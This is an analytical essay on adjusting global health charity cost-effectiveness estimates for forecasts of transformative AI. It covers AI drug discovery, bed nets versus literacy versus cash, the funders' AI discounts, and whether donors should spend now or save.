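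In March 2026, Medicines for Malaria Venture (MMV) released dd4gh, an open-source AI platform for malaria drug discovery that is free to researchers in global health. Cullinan (2026), in *New Open Source AI Platform Aims to Accelerate Malaria Drug Discovery*, quotes a chemist in Cape Town who says it saves "precious time and resources". Gates Foundation's *MMV Medicines for Malaria Venture* (2026) lists a grant of $4.8 million over two years for a machine-learning platform, which is less than the cost of one large mosquito net distribution.

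In a survey of 80 people in the drug industry, described in Axios' *How AI is supercharging drug development* (2026), respondents also reported that AI was cutting the time and cost of work before human trials by as much as 70%. But most of the delay comes later. OpenAI puts the median length of clinical development at 8.3 years, out of 12 to 15 years from first research to approval. Only 7.9% of drugs that enter human trials are approved, and trials have been getting longer.

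Regulatory review takes about ten months in the United States, which leaves three to six years for the work before trials. Cutting that time by 70% would save two to four years. A drug that would have taken 12 to 15 years would then take about 10 or 11, so one begun in 2027 would reach patients in about 2038.

There is less evidence that AI makes drugs more likely to work. Axios' *OpenAI lobbies for expanded AI role in life sciences* (2026) cites a 2025 paper in Nature Medicine which found that AI-discovered drugs failed mid-stage trials about as often as other drugs. But IQVIA (2026), a company that analyses the drug industry, reports higher success rates at small companies that built their research around AI, though no faster development across the industry. According to IntuitionLabs' *AI Drug Discovery FDA Approvals* (2026), the American regulator hadn't fully approved any drug that AI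 discovered or designed as of October 2026. But the drugs now finishing trials came from AI systems that are years old, so their results are a poor guide to what today's much better systems can design.

Trials are therefore the main point of disagreement. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has speculated that they might take only a year once AI designs better drugs. If the time spent on earlier work also fell by 70%, a drug begun in 2027 could be ready by about 2030. Teslo replies in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* that lack of intelligence is rarely the biggest barrier to progress today. A better drug makes a trial shorter if its effect is obvious, but researchers still have to recruit patients, and AI can't shorten the wait for side effects that take five years to appear.

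Companies also have little reason to develop drugs for diseases that mainly affect poor people. The Drugs for Neglected Diseases initiative (DNDi), a non-profit, has announced its first drug candidate with origins in AI. DNDi describes it as an antiviral for coronaviruses, which also threaten rich countries. It has not yet entered human trials.

Drugs also have to reach patients. Combination therapy transformed HIV treatment in rich countries from 1996, but most Africans who needed it had to wait until well into the 2000s, when generic manufacturers had cut the price and foreign donors were paying. Coefficient Giving's *Global Health and Wellbeing in an Era of Transformative AI* expects approval and distribution to become the bottleneck if AI produces decades of medical progress in a few years. It suggests building trial capacity in poorer countries now, because that takes a long time. If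 a drug arrives in 2038 and takes another ten years to reach rural Malawi, it comes too late for most of the young children whom bed nets protect today.

### Keeping people alive until a cure arrives

A programme that only delays death can still be very valuable if a cure is coming. Suppose a patient with HIV will die without treatment, and a funder pays for one more year of it. The patient gets that year and, if an affordable cure reaches their clinic during it, the rest of a normal life as well. If *c* is the chance of a cure that year and *L* is the number of years a cured patient could expect to live, one year of treatment is worth

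1 + *c* × *L*

years of life. With a 3% chance and 30 years to gain, that is 1.9 years, almost twice what an ordinary model would count.

Any bonus for keeping a patient alive until a cure is available should depend on the chance that the cure reaches the patient, not the chance that AGI arrives. Unless trials become much faster, the chance of receiving a cure should be close to zero for the next several years, so the bonus barely changes the estimated value of a grant for treatment in 2027. It matters more for a programme that could keep people alive into the 2040s.

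A bed net wears out within about three years, but malaria is most dangerous to young children, so surviving those years removes much of the risk. GiveWell's figures would overstate the number of full lives saved if its charities were saving the same few children every year. It concluded that this mostly isn't happening, partly because malaria hotspots move and different children are at highest risk each year. A child saved by a net therefore has a good chance of a long life even if no cure arrives.

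AI might also have saved the same person without the programme. A new drug developed with AI would come too late to prevent a malaria death in 2028. A chatbot might persuade a mother to take her feverish child to a clinic sooner, but if that would have prevented 2% of the deaths that the nets prevent, the value of the nets falls by only 2%.

Future medical advances from AI could reduce the value of the HPV vaccine much more. A girl who gets it at age ten in 2027 might avoid a cancer that would have killed her at 50, in 2067. If there is a 40% chance that AI would have produced a treatment in time to save her, the vaccine is worth 40% less. The chance that she would live much longer offsets little of this loss, because medicine that can keep people alive to 120 can probably cure cervical cancer too. The same medicine makes it more valuable to save a child who would otherwise have died in 2028.

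### Malaria prevention and later earnings

GiveWell credits malaria programmes with raising earnings as well as preventing deaths, so AI can raise one part of the estimate while lowering the other. The earnings figure comes mainly from research by the economist Hoyt Bleakley on malaria eradication in the United States. GiveWell takes a 16% gain in income from a childhood without malaria and divides it by 15 years, which gives about 1.1% for each year of protection.

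The Happier Lives Institute's *A dozen doubts about GiveWell's numbers* (2025) argues that this evidence comes from places very different from those where the charities work. It also calculates that GiveWell's figures imply nets are four times as cost-effective as cash at raising incomes. A discount more like the one GiveWell applies to deworming would reduce the programmes' total cost-effectiveness by at least 10%.

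The Happier Lives Institute also finds that the likely ways avoiding malaria could raise income don't explain most of the gain, which makes it hard to choose an after-arrival multiplier. If children who avoid malaria earn more because they learn more at school, the multiplier for schooling is a reasonable guess. If they earn more because they grow up stronger, the gain may last until machines can do farm work cheaply in Malawi, which could be much later.

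Suppose a malaria programme gets 75% of its value from saving lives and 25% from higher earnings between ages 18 and 57. In the example at the start, there was a 10% chance of catastrophe and a 20% chance of a good AI future, both in year 20. If the earnings gains vanish in both cases, that part of the programme keeps 74% of its value. If children in the good future live longer but are no richer, the extra life-years partly make up for the losses, and the programme's total value falls by 4%. If they are also ten times richer, its total value rises by 22%.

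## Weighing several AI futures in one model

A cut-off or a higher discount rate can only reduce a programme's benefits, so neither can represent a future in which AI makes a saved child's later years more valuable. Analysts need a method that lets AI raise some benefits and lower others, and that can combine several possible futures.

### The general formula

Start with the programme's ordinary benefit in year *t*, meaning what the model would count without AI. Let *S*(*t*) be the survival curve, here the probability that AI hasn't yet changed the beneficiaries' economy, and let *m* be the after-arrival multiplier. The expected benefit in that year is

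ordinary benefit × [*S*(*t*) + *m*(1 − *S*(*t*))]

Suppose there is a 40% chance that AI hasn't changed Malawian incomes by 2060, and that reading keeps half its value if AI has changed them. The gain from reading in 2060 then counts for 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.6, or 70% of its ordinary value. The analyst repeats this for every year, applies the ordinary discount rate and adds up the results.

The simpler methods are special cases of this formula. Truncation sets *m* to 0 and makes *S* drop from 1 to 0 at the cut-off. Adding a yearly chance *h* to the discount rate also sets *m* to 0, with *S*(*t*) equal to (1 − *h*)^*t*.

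With a 3.8% yearly chance of arrival and no lag, the literacy programme comes out as follows.

| After-arrival multiplier | Discounted years of the gain | Cost per income doubling | Multiple of GiveWell's benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.8 | $102 | 3.2 |
| 0.5 | 10.9 | $64 | 5.2 |
| 1 | 15.0 | $46 | 7.1 |
| 1.5 | 19.1 | $36 | 9.1 |

The value rises linearly with *m*, so an analyst can calculate it at *m* = 0 and *m* = 1 and work out every other value from those two. On this forecast, the programme reaches GiveWell's threshold of six when *m* is about 0.7.

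To combine several futures, the analyst gives each one a probability, works out the programme's total value in each, and takes the probability-weighted average of the totals. Averaging the multipliers first is quicker, but it's only safe if AI arrives on the same schedule in every future. Suppose there are even odds that AI arrives quickly (12.9% a year) and makes reading worthless, or arrives slowly (1.9% a year) and leaves its value unchanged. The literacy programme is worth 1.5 years of the gain in the first future and 15.0 in the second, an average of 8.3. Applying the average multiplier of 0.5 to both schedules gives 10.4, about a quarter too high. This is because reading loses its value in the same future in which AI arrives early, when more years of benefit are left to lose.

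### Choosing the futures

Coefficient Giving's call for proposals on transformative AI and global health describes four futures, two about medicine and two about the economy.

In the first future, a "compressed 21st century", AI produces decades of biological progress in a few years. In the second, AI speeds up drug design far more than it speeds up laboratory work, trials, regulatory review or manufacturing.

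The third is explosive economic growth. This would make it technically possible to end global poverty, but that would happen only if rich countries were willing to share the gains and somebody found a way to get the money to people. In the fourth, AI closes off a route poor countries have used to develop. Companies move factories back to rich countries, invest less in poor ones, and automate the call centre and software work they used to outsource. South Asia and sub-Saharan Africa would have many young workers and too few jobs. Governments that rely on taxing wages would also have less to spend on health and welfare.

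Coefficient Giving doesn't assign probabilities to these futures, and an analyst can't just choose four probabilities that add to 100%, because the futures overlap. A country could get a new malaria drug and lose its call centres in the same year. The list also leaves out catastrophes, which another of Coefficient Giving's funds covers, and the possibility that little changes.

The analyst has to build a set of futures, exactly one of which will happen. A handful is enough. Each should differ from the others in a way that affects the programmes being compared, such as how long people live, what they earn or whether being able to read still raises their pay.

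### How the Cross-Cause Fund does it

Rethink Priorities' Cross-Cause Fund, launched in May 2026, splits donations between other funds that work on global health, animal welfare and global catastrophes. To decide the split, Rethink Priorities discounts every fund that doesn't work on AI risk to account for the chance of a near-term AI catastrophe (Rethink Priorities, 2026, *Announcing the Rethink Priorities Cross-Cause Fund*).

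A reader, Chris Leong, doubted that 46% of the money should go to ordinary animal welfare projects given AI progress, and asked whether the discount covered only extinction. Marcus Davis of Rethink Priorities replied that it was a blanket 40% discount, meant to cover both a catastrophe and the chance that AI makes today's work pointless. Davis had based the figure on personal judgement and an informal poll of several people, including some at AI labs. Davis called it an approximation and hoped to replace it with something more rigorous, such as a formal survey.

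The 40% cut applied equally to bed nets, lead paint, hens and pandemic prevention, so it couldn't change how they compared with each other, even though AI would probably affect them very differently.

The discount also made surprisingly little difference to AI safety's share of the money. According to Davis, raising it to 90% doesn't send much more to AI work. Rethink Priorities' *How the Donor Compass model works*, a worked example using data from March 2026, helps explain this. Donors who accept long shots and care about the far future give a biosecurity fund a score of around 10^31, because it might help prevent extinction. GiveWell's fund scores about 20,000, so it gets nothing from them with or without a discount. Donors who distrust extreme outcomes give the AI fund a negative score, so GiveWell's fund would still beat it if its own score were cut by 90%. In both cases, the donor's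 attitude to risk matters far more than the discount.

Rethink Priorities has since changed its method. According to its *Methodology*, each fund now has its own AI multiplier, which can be above 1, and extinction risk is a separate part of the model. Two further factors between 0 and 1 apply to each of six periods: 0–4, 5–9, 10–19, 20–99, 100–499 and 500 or more years from now. One allows for effects that fade, and the other for the worry that nobody can tell whether distant effects are good or bad. Its *Frequently asked questions* adds that AI's effect on each fund is now a fixed input, so donors with different moral views share the same AI assumptions. Rethink Priorities is still preparing an analysis of how sensitive its results are to the inputs, so the best public guide to how much AI affects where the money goes is Davis's remark about the old discount.

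This is a clear improvement, because the model can now show AI helping one fund and hurting another. But the periods have very little effect on the results for global health, because the model must be counting each person's whole life at the moment the programme saves it, much as GiveWell's lump sum does. In the worked example, GiveWell's fund produces about 13,000 years of life per $1 million, and 90% of them fall in the first five years. At 60 years each, the total is roughly 217 people, who could live only about 1,100 years between them in five years. Setting the factor for years 20–99 to zero would remove only 0.5% of these life-years, although most of the children would live most of their lives in that period.

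So only the fund's AI multiplier can account for how AI affects those later decades. That multiplier also has to average over everything the fund supports, including programmes that AI might affect in opposite ways. It's best to calculate a multiplier from the year-by-year formula, by dividing the programme's value with AI by its value without AI.

### Literacy, bed nets and cash

The comparison below uses four futures and, to simplify the arithmetic, assumes that any change comes at the end of year 20, in 2047. Averaging the AI Futures Project's short forecast and the expert survey gives a 55% chance of AGI by 2032. With a 15-year lag, that implies a 55% chance of a change by 2047. The probabilities of the last three futures add up to 55%, but the split between them is only illustrative.

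1. **Little change (45%).** Incomes and lifespans are about what analysts would predict without AI.
2. **Shared boom (15%).** People become ten times richer and live 30 years longer. Transfers make up 60% of their income, so reading has a multiplier of only 0.3.
3. **Lost rung (30%).** Incomes halve, medicine barely improves and no transfers arrive. Reading has a multiplier of 0.75.
4. **Catastrophe (10%).** Everyone dies.

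If people survive the change, the average multiplier for reading is 0.6, the central figure for basic literacy.

Literacy still costs $10 per child, and bed nets cost $5,000 for each five-year-old they save. That child would ordinarily live another 60 years, and the Cross-Cause Fund's data imply a cost of about $4,600 for 60 years of life, so the price for nets is reasonable. In 2024 GiveWell estimated that GiveDirectly's cash transfers were three to four times as cost-effective as its benchmark, or roughly $94 per income doubling. Nearly all of the benefit of cash comes within ten years, so none of these futures affects it.

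The calculation follows GiveWell in discounting earnings but not years of life, and it leaves out the nets' effect on earnings. The table gives the income doublings that each programme produces per $1,000.

| Future | Probability | Literacy | Bed nets | Cash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little change | 45% | 22 | 27 | 11 |
| Shared boom | 15% | 14 | 87 | 11 |
| Lost rung | 30% | 19 | 19 | 11 |
| Catastrophe | 10% | 11 | 9 | 11 |
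| Weighted average | | 19 | 32 | 11 |

AI widens the nets' lead over literacy. Nets now cost $32 per doubling instead of $37, and literacy costs $54 instead of $46. However, about two fifths of the nets' average value comes from the shared boom, which has only a 15% chance of happening. A reader who values a year of life equally at any income would ignore both the higher incomes in the boom and the lower ones in the lost-rung future. Nets then cost about $37 per doubling, which is still well ahead of literacy.

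In the Cross-Cause Fund's format, with extinction left out, the AI multipliers would be about 0.9 for literacy, 1.3 for nets and 1 for cash. The original discount would have multiplied all three by 0.6. The multiplier for nets is a weighted average of 3.2 in the boom, 0.7 in the lost-rung future and 1 if little changes. A risk-averse donor would want to see those three figures as well as the average.

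### Where the ranking changes

Funders will disagree about these probabilities, but they don't always need to agree on them. The analyst can look for the switching point, which is the value of an uncertain number at which the better choice changes. Funders then only have to judge whether the probability is above or below that point.

Literacy would match nets in the table only if reading's average multiplier after AI were 3.3, almost twice the top of the plausible range. People who disagree about the value of reading in 2060 can therefore still agree to buy nets at $5,000 per life saved.

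At $7,000 per life saved, nets might not beat literacy. They would still pass GiveWell's threshold, but without AI they produce 19 doublings per $1,000 and literacy produces 22. With the four futures included, nets produce 23 and literacy 19, so nets do better. The next table shows how likely the shared boom has to be for nets to beat literacy at this price. It keeps the chances of little change and catastrophe fixed, so any probability taken from the boom goes to the lost-rung future.

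| Reading's average multiplier after AI | Nets are better if the chance of a shared boom is above |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 0.6 | 7% |
| 1 | 11% |
| 1.7 | 18% |

Suppose one adviser puts the chance of a shared boom at 10% and another puts it at 30%. If both accept a multiplier of 0.6, they should both choose nets, so they don't need to resolve the difference. An adviser who puts the chance at 3% should choose literacy. That disagreement is worth discussing because it affects the choice, and it's mainly about whether poor countries would share in an AI boom.

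The choice between literacy and cash depends mostly on when AI changes rural incomes. Cash is better only if literacy loses more than about 51% of its ordinary value. If the change comes in 2047, literacy can't lose that much, because half of its value will already have arrived. If the change comes in 2037, 86% of the value is still to come, and cash is better if the probability of the change multiplied by (1 − *m*) is above about 0.6, where *m* is the share of its remaining value that literacy keeps. Someone who is 80% sure that AI will have changed rural incomes by 2037, and who thinks reading will then keep a fifth of its value, gets 0.64 and should prefer cash. But with the report's central lag of 15 years between AGI and the change in rural incomes, AGI would have to have existed since 2022, so this view is reasonable only if the lag is much shorter.

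Some switching points have little to do with AI. If the analyst discounts years of life at 1.4% a year for general uncertainty, nets at $5,000 per life produce 18 doublings per $1,000 without AI, which puts them behind literacy's 22. With the four futures they produce 20, just ahead of literacy's 19. So a choice about discounting that many readers would skip over matters as much to this ranking as the whole AI forecast. (Part of the 1.4% may already be for AI, in which case this calculation counts it twice.)

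### False precision and one-sided adjustments

A lead of 20 to 19 is effectively a tie, because the probabilities behind it are guesses and moving a few percentage points from one future to another would reverse it. Rethink Priorities likewise says that many splits close to the one it publishes for the Cross-Cause Fund are probably just as defensible. It publishes a single split because a fund has to allocate every dollar. An analyst who finds a tie should say so and choose on other grounds, such as how good the evidence is for each programme today.

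Extreme futures cause a worse problem, because a tiny probability can dominate the average. Suppose one percentage point of the shared boom's 15% is a future in which people live for 1,400 years. That raises the nets' average value by nearly half. For donors who distrust such results, Rethink Priorities' *Data Viewer (user guide) for Donor Compass and Cross-Cause Fund* describes a risk profile that counts outcomes in full up to the 97.5th percentile, then reduces their weight to 1% at the 99th and to zero by the 99.9th. This would give the 1,400-year lives almost no weight and leave the rest of the boom in place. The exact cut-offs are arbitrary, so it makes sense to report the result with and without them.

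Analysts can also easily adjust in only one direction. The Cross-Cause Fund's original discount could lower a programme's score but never raise it, and an analyst who starts by listing AI's risks will probably find only reductions. In the example, counting only the lost-rung future and the catastrophe, and treating the boom as if little had changed, lowers the value of nets by 16%. Counting only the boom raises it by 34%, and counting all of these futures raises it by 18%, so an analyst who counted only the risks would have adjusted the value in the wrong direction.

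## Whether to spend sooner

Comparing literacy programmes with bed nets helps a funder decide what to buy with this year's money. How much to spend this year is a separate decision, because it depends on what the same dollars could do later. A funder who accepts that AI makes reading lessons less valuable could buy bed nets now, or invest the money and give it away after AGI. People who think transformative AI is near disagree about which is right.

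### Fast and slow programmes

In 2022 Tristan Cook published a simple model of how a funder with a fixed sum of money should respond to AGI forecasts. In the model, fast programmes, such as supplying pain relief, do all their good within a year. Slow ones, such as schooling or animal welfare laws, help in the first year and keep helping for many more. The literacy programme is slower than anything in the model, since its pupils gain nothing until year 8.

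Each year the funder chooses how much to spend on fast programmes, *f*, and slow programmes, *s*. If *M* is the money left and *r* the interest rate, *M* changes by *rM* − *f* − *s* a year. Slow spending builds up a stock of continuing benefits, which fades at a fixed rate. Both kinds of spending have diminishing returns, because the funder pays for the best opportunities first.

The model's other inputs are an AGI forecast, a discount rate for other risks, and the chance of a one-year warning before AGI. After a warning, the funder spends all its remaining money on fast programmes, since slow ones would have no time to pay off. A likely warning is therefore a reason to hold some money back.

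Cook compares two cases that differ only in their AGI forecasts, and finds that the funder should spend more on fast programmes in the case where AGI is expected sooner. In the first case, AGI has a 50% chance of arriving by 2040 and a 75% chance by 2061. In the second, it has a 50% chance by 2030 and a 75% chance by 2040. In both cases, the best fast programme does five times as much good as the best slow one in the first year, but only a quarter as much in the long run. Both also assume that money grows by 5% a year, that the discount rate is 3%, and that there is a 50% chance of a warning.

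In a rough calculation, if the slow programme's first-year benefit is 1, the fast programme is worth 5. With a 3% discount rate and no AGI, the slow programme is worth about 13. If AGI is equally likely to arrive each year and ends the benefits, the slow programme is worth about 9 with a 50% chance of AGI by 2040, and 6.5 with a 50% chance by 2030. Its value falls to 5 only if there is a 50% chance of AGI within about five years. The best slow programme is therefore still worth more than the best fast one in both of Cook's cases, and the funder buys fast programmes partly because the best slow ones run out.

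Cook built the model for illustration and warned that its results are sensitive to the inputs. The model assumes that opportunities to do good stay the same over time, and that slow programmes lose all their value the moment AGI arrives. These programmes would look much better if there were a 15-year lag before AI affected rural incomes.

A year may also be too short to spend a large sum well. Coefficient Giving promised $1 billion to GiveWell's recommendations for 2026, and four months later, by 30 November, it had funded $373 million of grants, according to Reid (2026), in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*.

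Jackson Wagner thinks such a funder should prepare for AI instead, which is most convincing as an objection to this final burst of spending. In *Do short AI timelines demand short Giving timelines?*, Cook agreed that "dumping" money at the last minute is a bit silly, but still thought spending faster beforehand was reasonable. That seems right for a funder whose money has to go to global health.

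A funder who switches to AI safety still has to decide when to spend. Center on Long-Term Risk's *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* estimates that funders who spend just over 1% of their money a year could do as much as 40% worse than they would on the best schedule. A reader who checked the equations thought they contained mistakes large enough to make the numbers unreliable.

### Coefficient Giving's billion dollars

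Coefficient Giving's *Allocating $175M to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2026* (2025) announced the 2026 budget and a bar of about 2,000x for global health grants in December. In July 2026, Coefficient Giving raised the budget to $1 billion and lowered the bar to about 1,000x. At 1,000x, grants have to do as much good per dollar as giving $1,000 to someone who earns $50,000 a year, or save each year of healthy life for $100 or less. At 2,000x, the limit was $50.

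This matters a lot for a programme near the threshold. Coefficient Giving treats nine times GiveWell's benchmark as roughly 2,000x, for a set of grants with 77% of its benefits from health. It also gives health 25% more weight than GiveWell does. Without that bonus, the literacy programme scores about 1,300x, so it would have failed in December and passed in July with no change in its estimated benefits. It would also have failed GiveWell's old threshold of eight times the benchmark. GiveWell sets its threshold at the level above which it expects to be able to fund every programme, so the threshold falls when it expects more money.

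Coefficient Giving spent faster mainly because it expects much more money for global health in the next few years, both from other donors and from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. That money will pay for many of the best remaining opportunities, so a dollar can do more good before it arrives. Charities also need time to hire staff and expand into new regions before they can use much larger sums.

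Transformative AI was the secondary reason to spend sooner, because a fixed sum does more good before the world gets richer and needs less aid. A third reason was that Good Ventures has long wanted to spend faster.

The first two reasons are connected, because much of the expected money depends on how much AI companies are worth. Manifund's *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion* says that many future donors hold shares in Anthropic and OpenAI that they can't yet sell. Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026) describes a plan to pay for bed nets with the same kind of wealth, though Coefficient Giving accepts that the funding it expects might not materialise. Spending early will have been right if AI booms, because there will be plenty of money later and perhaps less need for it. But if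 AI disappoints, the money may never come and poor people will need help for longer.

Dalva argued in a short forum post that the decision was bad because donations to other causes, including AI and biosecurity, should do much more good over ten years. A commenter pointed out that Coefficient Giving has far more than $1 billion to give away, so the money may not have come from those causes.

The July announcement described the increase as a "one-off surge", and in September Coefficient Giving still called it temporary. Reid then announced another $3.5 billion for 2027 and 2028, including $2 billion for malaria, bringing the total to $4.5 billion over three years. Reid attributes the increase mainly to Tuna and Moskovitz's wish to give faster, and supports it with the arguments about future funding and capacity. Reid doesn't mention AI, but describes the reasoning as largely the same as in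 July.

### The case for saving

Other people who expect transformative AI soon conclude that donors should wait. In Forethought's *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, Will MacAskill and Tom Davidson argue that investments could plausibly grow 10- to 100-fold. They think donors should spend most of their money during the intelligence explosion, when AI rapidly improves itself. Charities struggle to grow today because they can't hire enough good people, and AI workers could remove that limit. Forethought's *How Philanthropy Might Help Us Reach Better Futures* (2026) also discusses what money might buy after superintelligence arrives, so AGI needn't be a deadline for giving.

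In *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, a household's share of AI labour depends on its wealth when transformative AI is invented. This pushes up interest rates before AI arrives, which rewards saving. But anyone who expects a return of 10 to 100 times has to believe that the market has badly underpriced AI companies. MacAskill and Davidson believe this, but a donor who disagrees should expect a much more ordinary return.

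Rethink Priorities also thinks that donors who don't mind risk should consider saving a decent proportion of their portfolio, because AI may bring high returns and new things to fund. As a rule of thumb, it suggests giving "at least 2-8% over the entire period before TAI" (transformative AI). It doesn't say what the percentage is of. If it means the donor's portfolio, as the surrounding advice suggests, someone with $100,000 invested would give at least $2,000 to $8,000 in total before transformative AI.

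Large funders usually give much faster than this. In 2022 Open Philanthropy thought its best strategy for programmes like GiveWell's was to spend 8–10% of the relevant assets every year. The rule is also a minimum with exceptions, and Rethink Priorities advises donors to give more now if they worry about AI safety or think transformative AI is unlikely within a decade. A donor who trusts the expert survey is in the second group, because the survey implies only a 20% chance of AGI by 2039.

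Donors who want to save also disagree widely about how much to give away soon. According to Manifund, a platform for funding charitable projects, a draft by MacAskill suggested that a large donor might give away 5% of their philanthropic budget before the end of 2029. Manifund puts the figure at 30–50%. It argues that giving now builds organisations and teaches donors what works, and that donors can't rush either of these later.

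Manifund also points out that everyone else's AI shares would grow too. A donor with $1 billion might provide half of all philanthropic funding this year. If the donor waits until the $1 billion becomes $10 billion, other donors might be giving a trillion dollars a year, and the $10 billion would be 1% of the total. This matters for global health because cheap opportunities are limited. GiveWell reports that more than four million young children die each year in low- and middle-income countries. If saving each child cost $5,000, saving them all would cost a little over $20 billion a year, so donors with a trillion would have to pay far more for each extra life.

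Donors can also spread their giving over time. In *Donation timing under uncertainty about AI timelines*, a donor who knew the date of the singularity, when AI transforms the world, would give equal amounts each year until then. Suppose it is equally likely to be 5 or 30 years away. The donor would give a fifth of their money this year in the first case and a thirtieth in the second, so a reasonable compromise is the average, about 12%. If the singularity hasn't happened after five years, 25 years remain and the next gift falls to 4% of what is left. The method leaves out investment returns, so it can't show whether it is better to wait.

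### A worked example

Suppose a donor has $10,000 in 2027. They can buy bed nets now, at $5,000 per life saved, or invest the money and buy nets in 2037. Giving now saves two lives. If the investment grows by a factor *R*, the cost of saving a life rises by a factor *k*, and there is a probability *q* that the money will still be useful, then investing saves

2 × *q* × *R*/*k*

lives on average. Investing is therefore better if *q* × *R* is greater than *k*. The table adds one assumption at a time, and the numbers are only illustrative.

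| Assumption added | Lives saved by investing |
|---|---|
| The money grows by 5% a year after inflation | 3.3 |
| Saving a life costs $8,000 by 2037 | 2.0 |
| There is a 20% chance that the money is no use | 1.6 |
| There is a 10% chance that the money grows tenfold | 2.7 |
| In the tenfold case, saving a life costs $80,000 | 1.6 |

Money saved for later might be no use because everyone has died, a government has taxed away the gains, or nobody needs bed nets any more. Donors may also lose interest in giving. Forethought suggests they could guard against this by handing the money irrevocably to an independent foundation.

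In this example, a 10% chance of a huge return makes investing better than spending now only if saving a life after an AI boom costs less than about $17,400. The donor therefore has to predict how much other donors will give as well as how AI shares will perform.

Whether to save money for later cash transfers depends on how poor the recipients will be. GiveDirectly's transfers cost about $94 per income doubling. If investments and poor people's incomes both rise tenfold, $1,000 becomes $10,000 but a doubling costs $940, so the donor can fund only as many doublings as today. If investments rise tenfold while incomes in Malawi halve, a doubling costs $47 and the saved money does 20 times as much good. Caleb Maresca argued similarly for saving in *Do short AI timelines demand short Giving timelines?*, on the grounds that AI could leave billions of people without work or savings. Cook thought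 it more likely that money would be useless after AGI.

Waiting is worse for programmes with slow benefits. Reading lessons in 2037 would raise earnings from 2045 to 2084, and more of those years would fall after AI has changed incomes than if the lessons were given in 2027. With the even mix of forecasts, a 15-year lag and a multiplier of 0, lessons in 2027 keep 61% of their ordinary value, compared with 36% for lessons in 2037. A donor who waits can choose something else in 2037, which limits the loss.

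### When a gift replaces a large funder's money

Forethought thinks the case for waiting is much weaker for small donors. One likely reason is that a small donor can give everything away this year without running out of good opportunities. But if a large funder would have paid for the same programme anyway, the small donor's gift just leaves that funder with more money.

There is some evidence that this happens. Coefficient Giving expected GiveWell to raise $421 million from other donors in 2024, but it raised $307 million. The shortfall left better opportunities unfunded. This was one of the smaller reasons Coefficient Giving viewed further grants to GiveWell more favourably. If other donors had given more, Coefficient Giving would have had less reason to make those grants.

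Suppose someone gives $100 to a net campaign, and a large fund responds by spending $100 less on nets. The fund spends its money evenly over ten years. If money has an even chance of becoming useless after four years, the fund will on average spend only $70 of the $100 it saved. If it spends that $70 on programmes six times as cost-effective as GiveWell's benchmark, the gift does as much good as $100 spent at 4.2 times the benchmark. The donor would do better to fund a programme at five times the benchmark, which the large fund would reject.

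Cook published a similar calculation using Open Philanthropy's likely spending at the time. A small donor's gift to GiveWell's top charities was worth about 55% of its apparent value given a 50% chance of AGI by 2039, and about 35% given a 50% chance by 2030. These figures assume that the gift replaces the fund's money entirely and that the fund never speeds up its spending. Coefficient Giving has since sped up a lot, so the loss should now be smaller. Reid also expects GiveWell to keep finding more good programmes than it can fund, even with the extra $3.5 billion. If so, some of a small donor's gift will fund work that would not otherwise have happened.

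A donor who agrees with Forethought could even welcome the replacement. If money will do more good during the intelligence explosion than it does now, leaving a large fund with an extra $100 is a way to save for that period.
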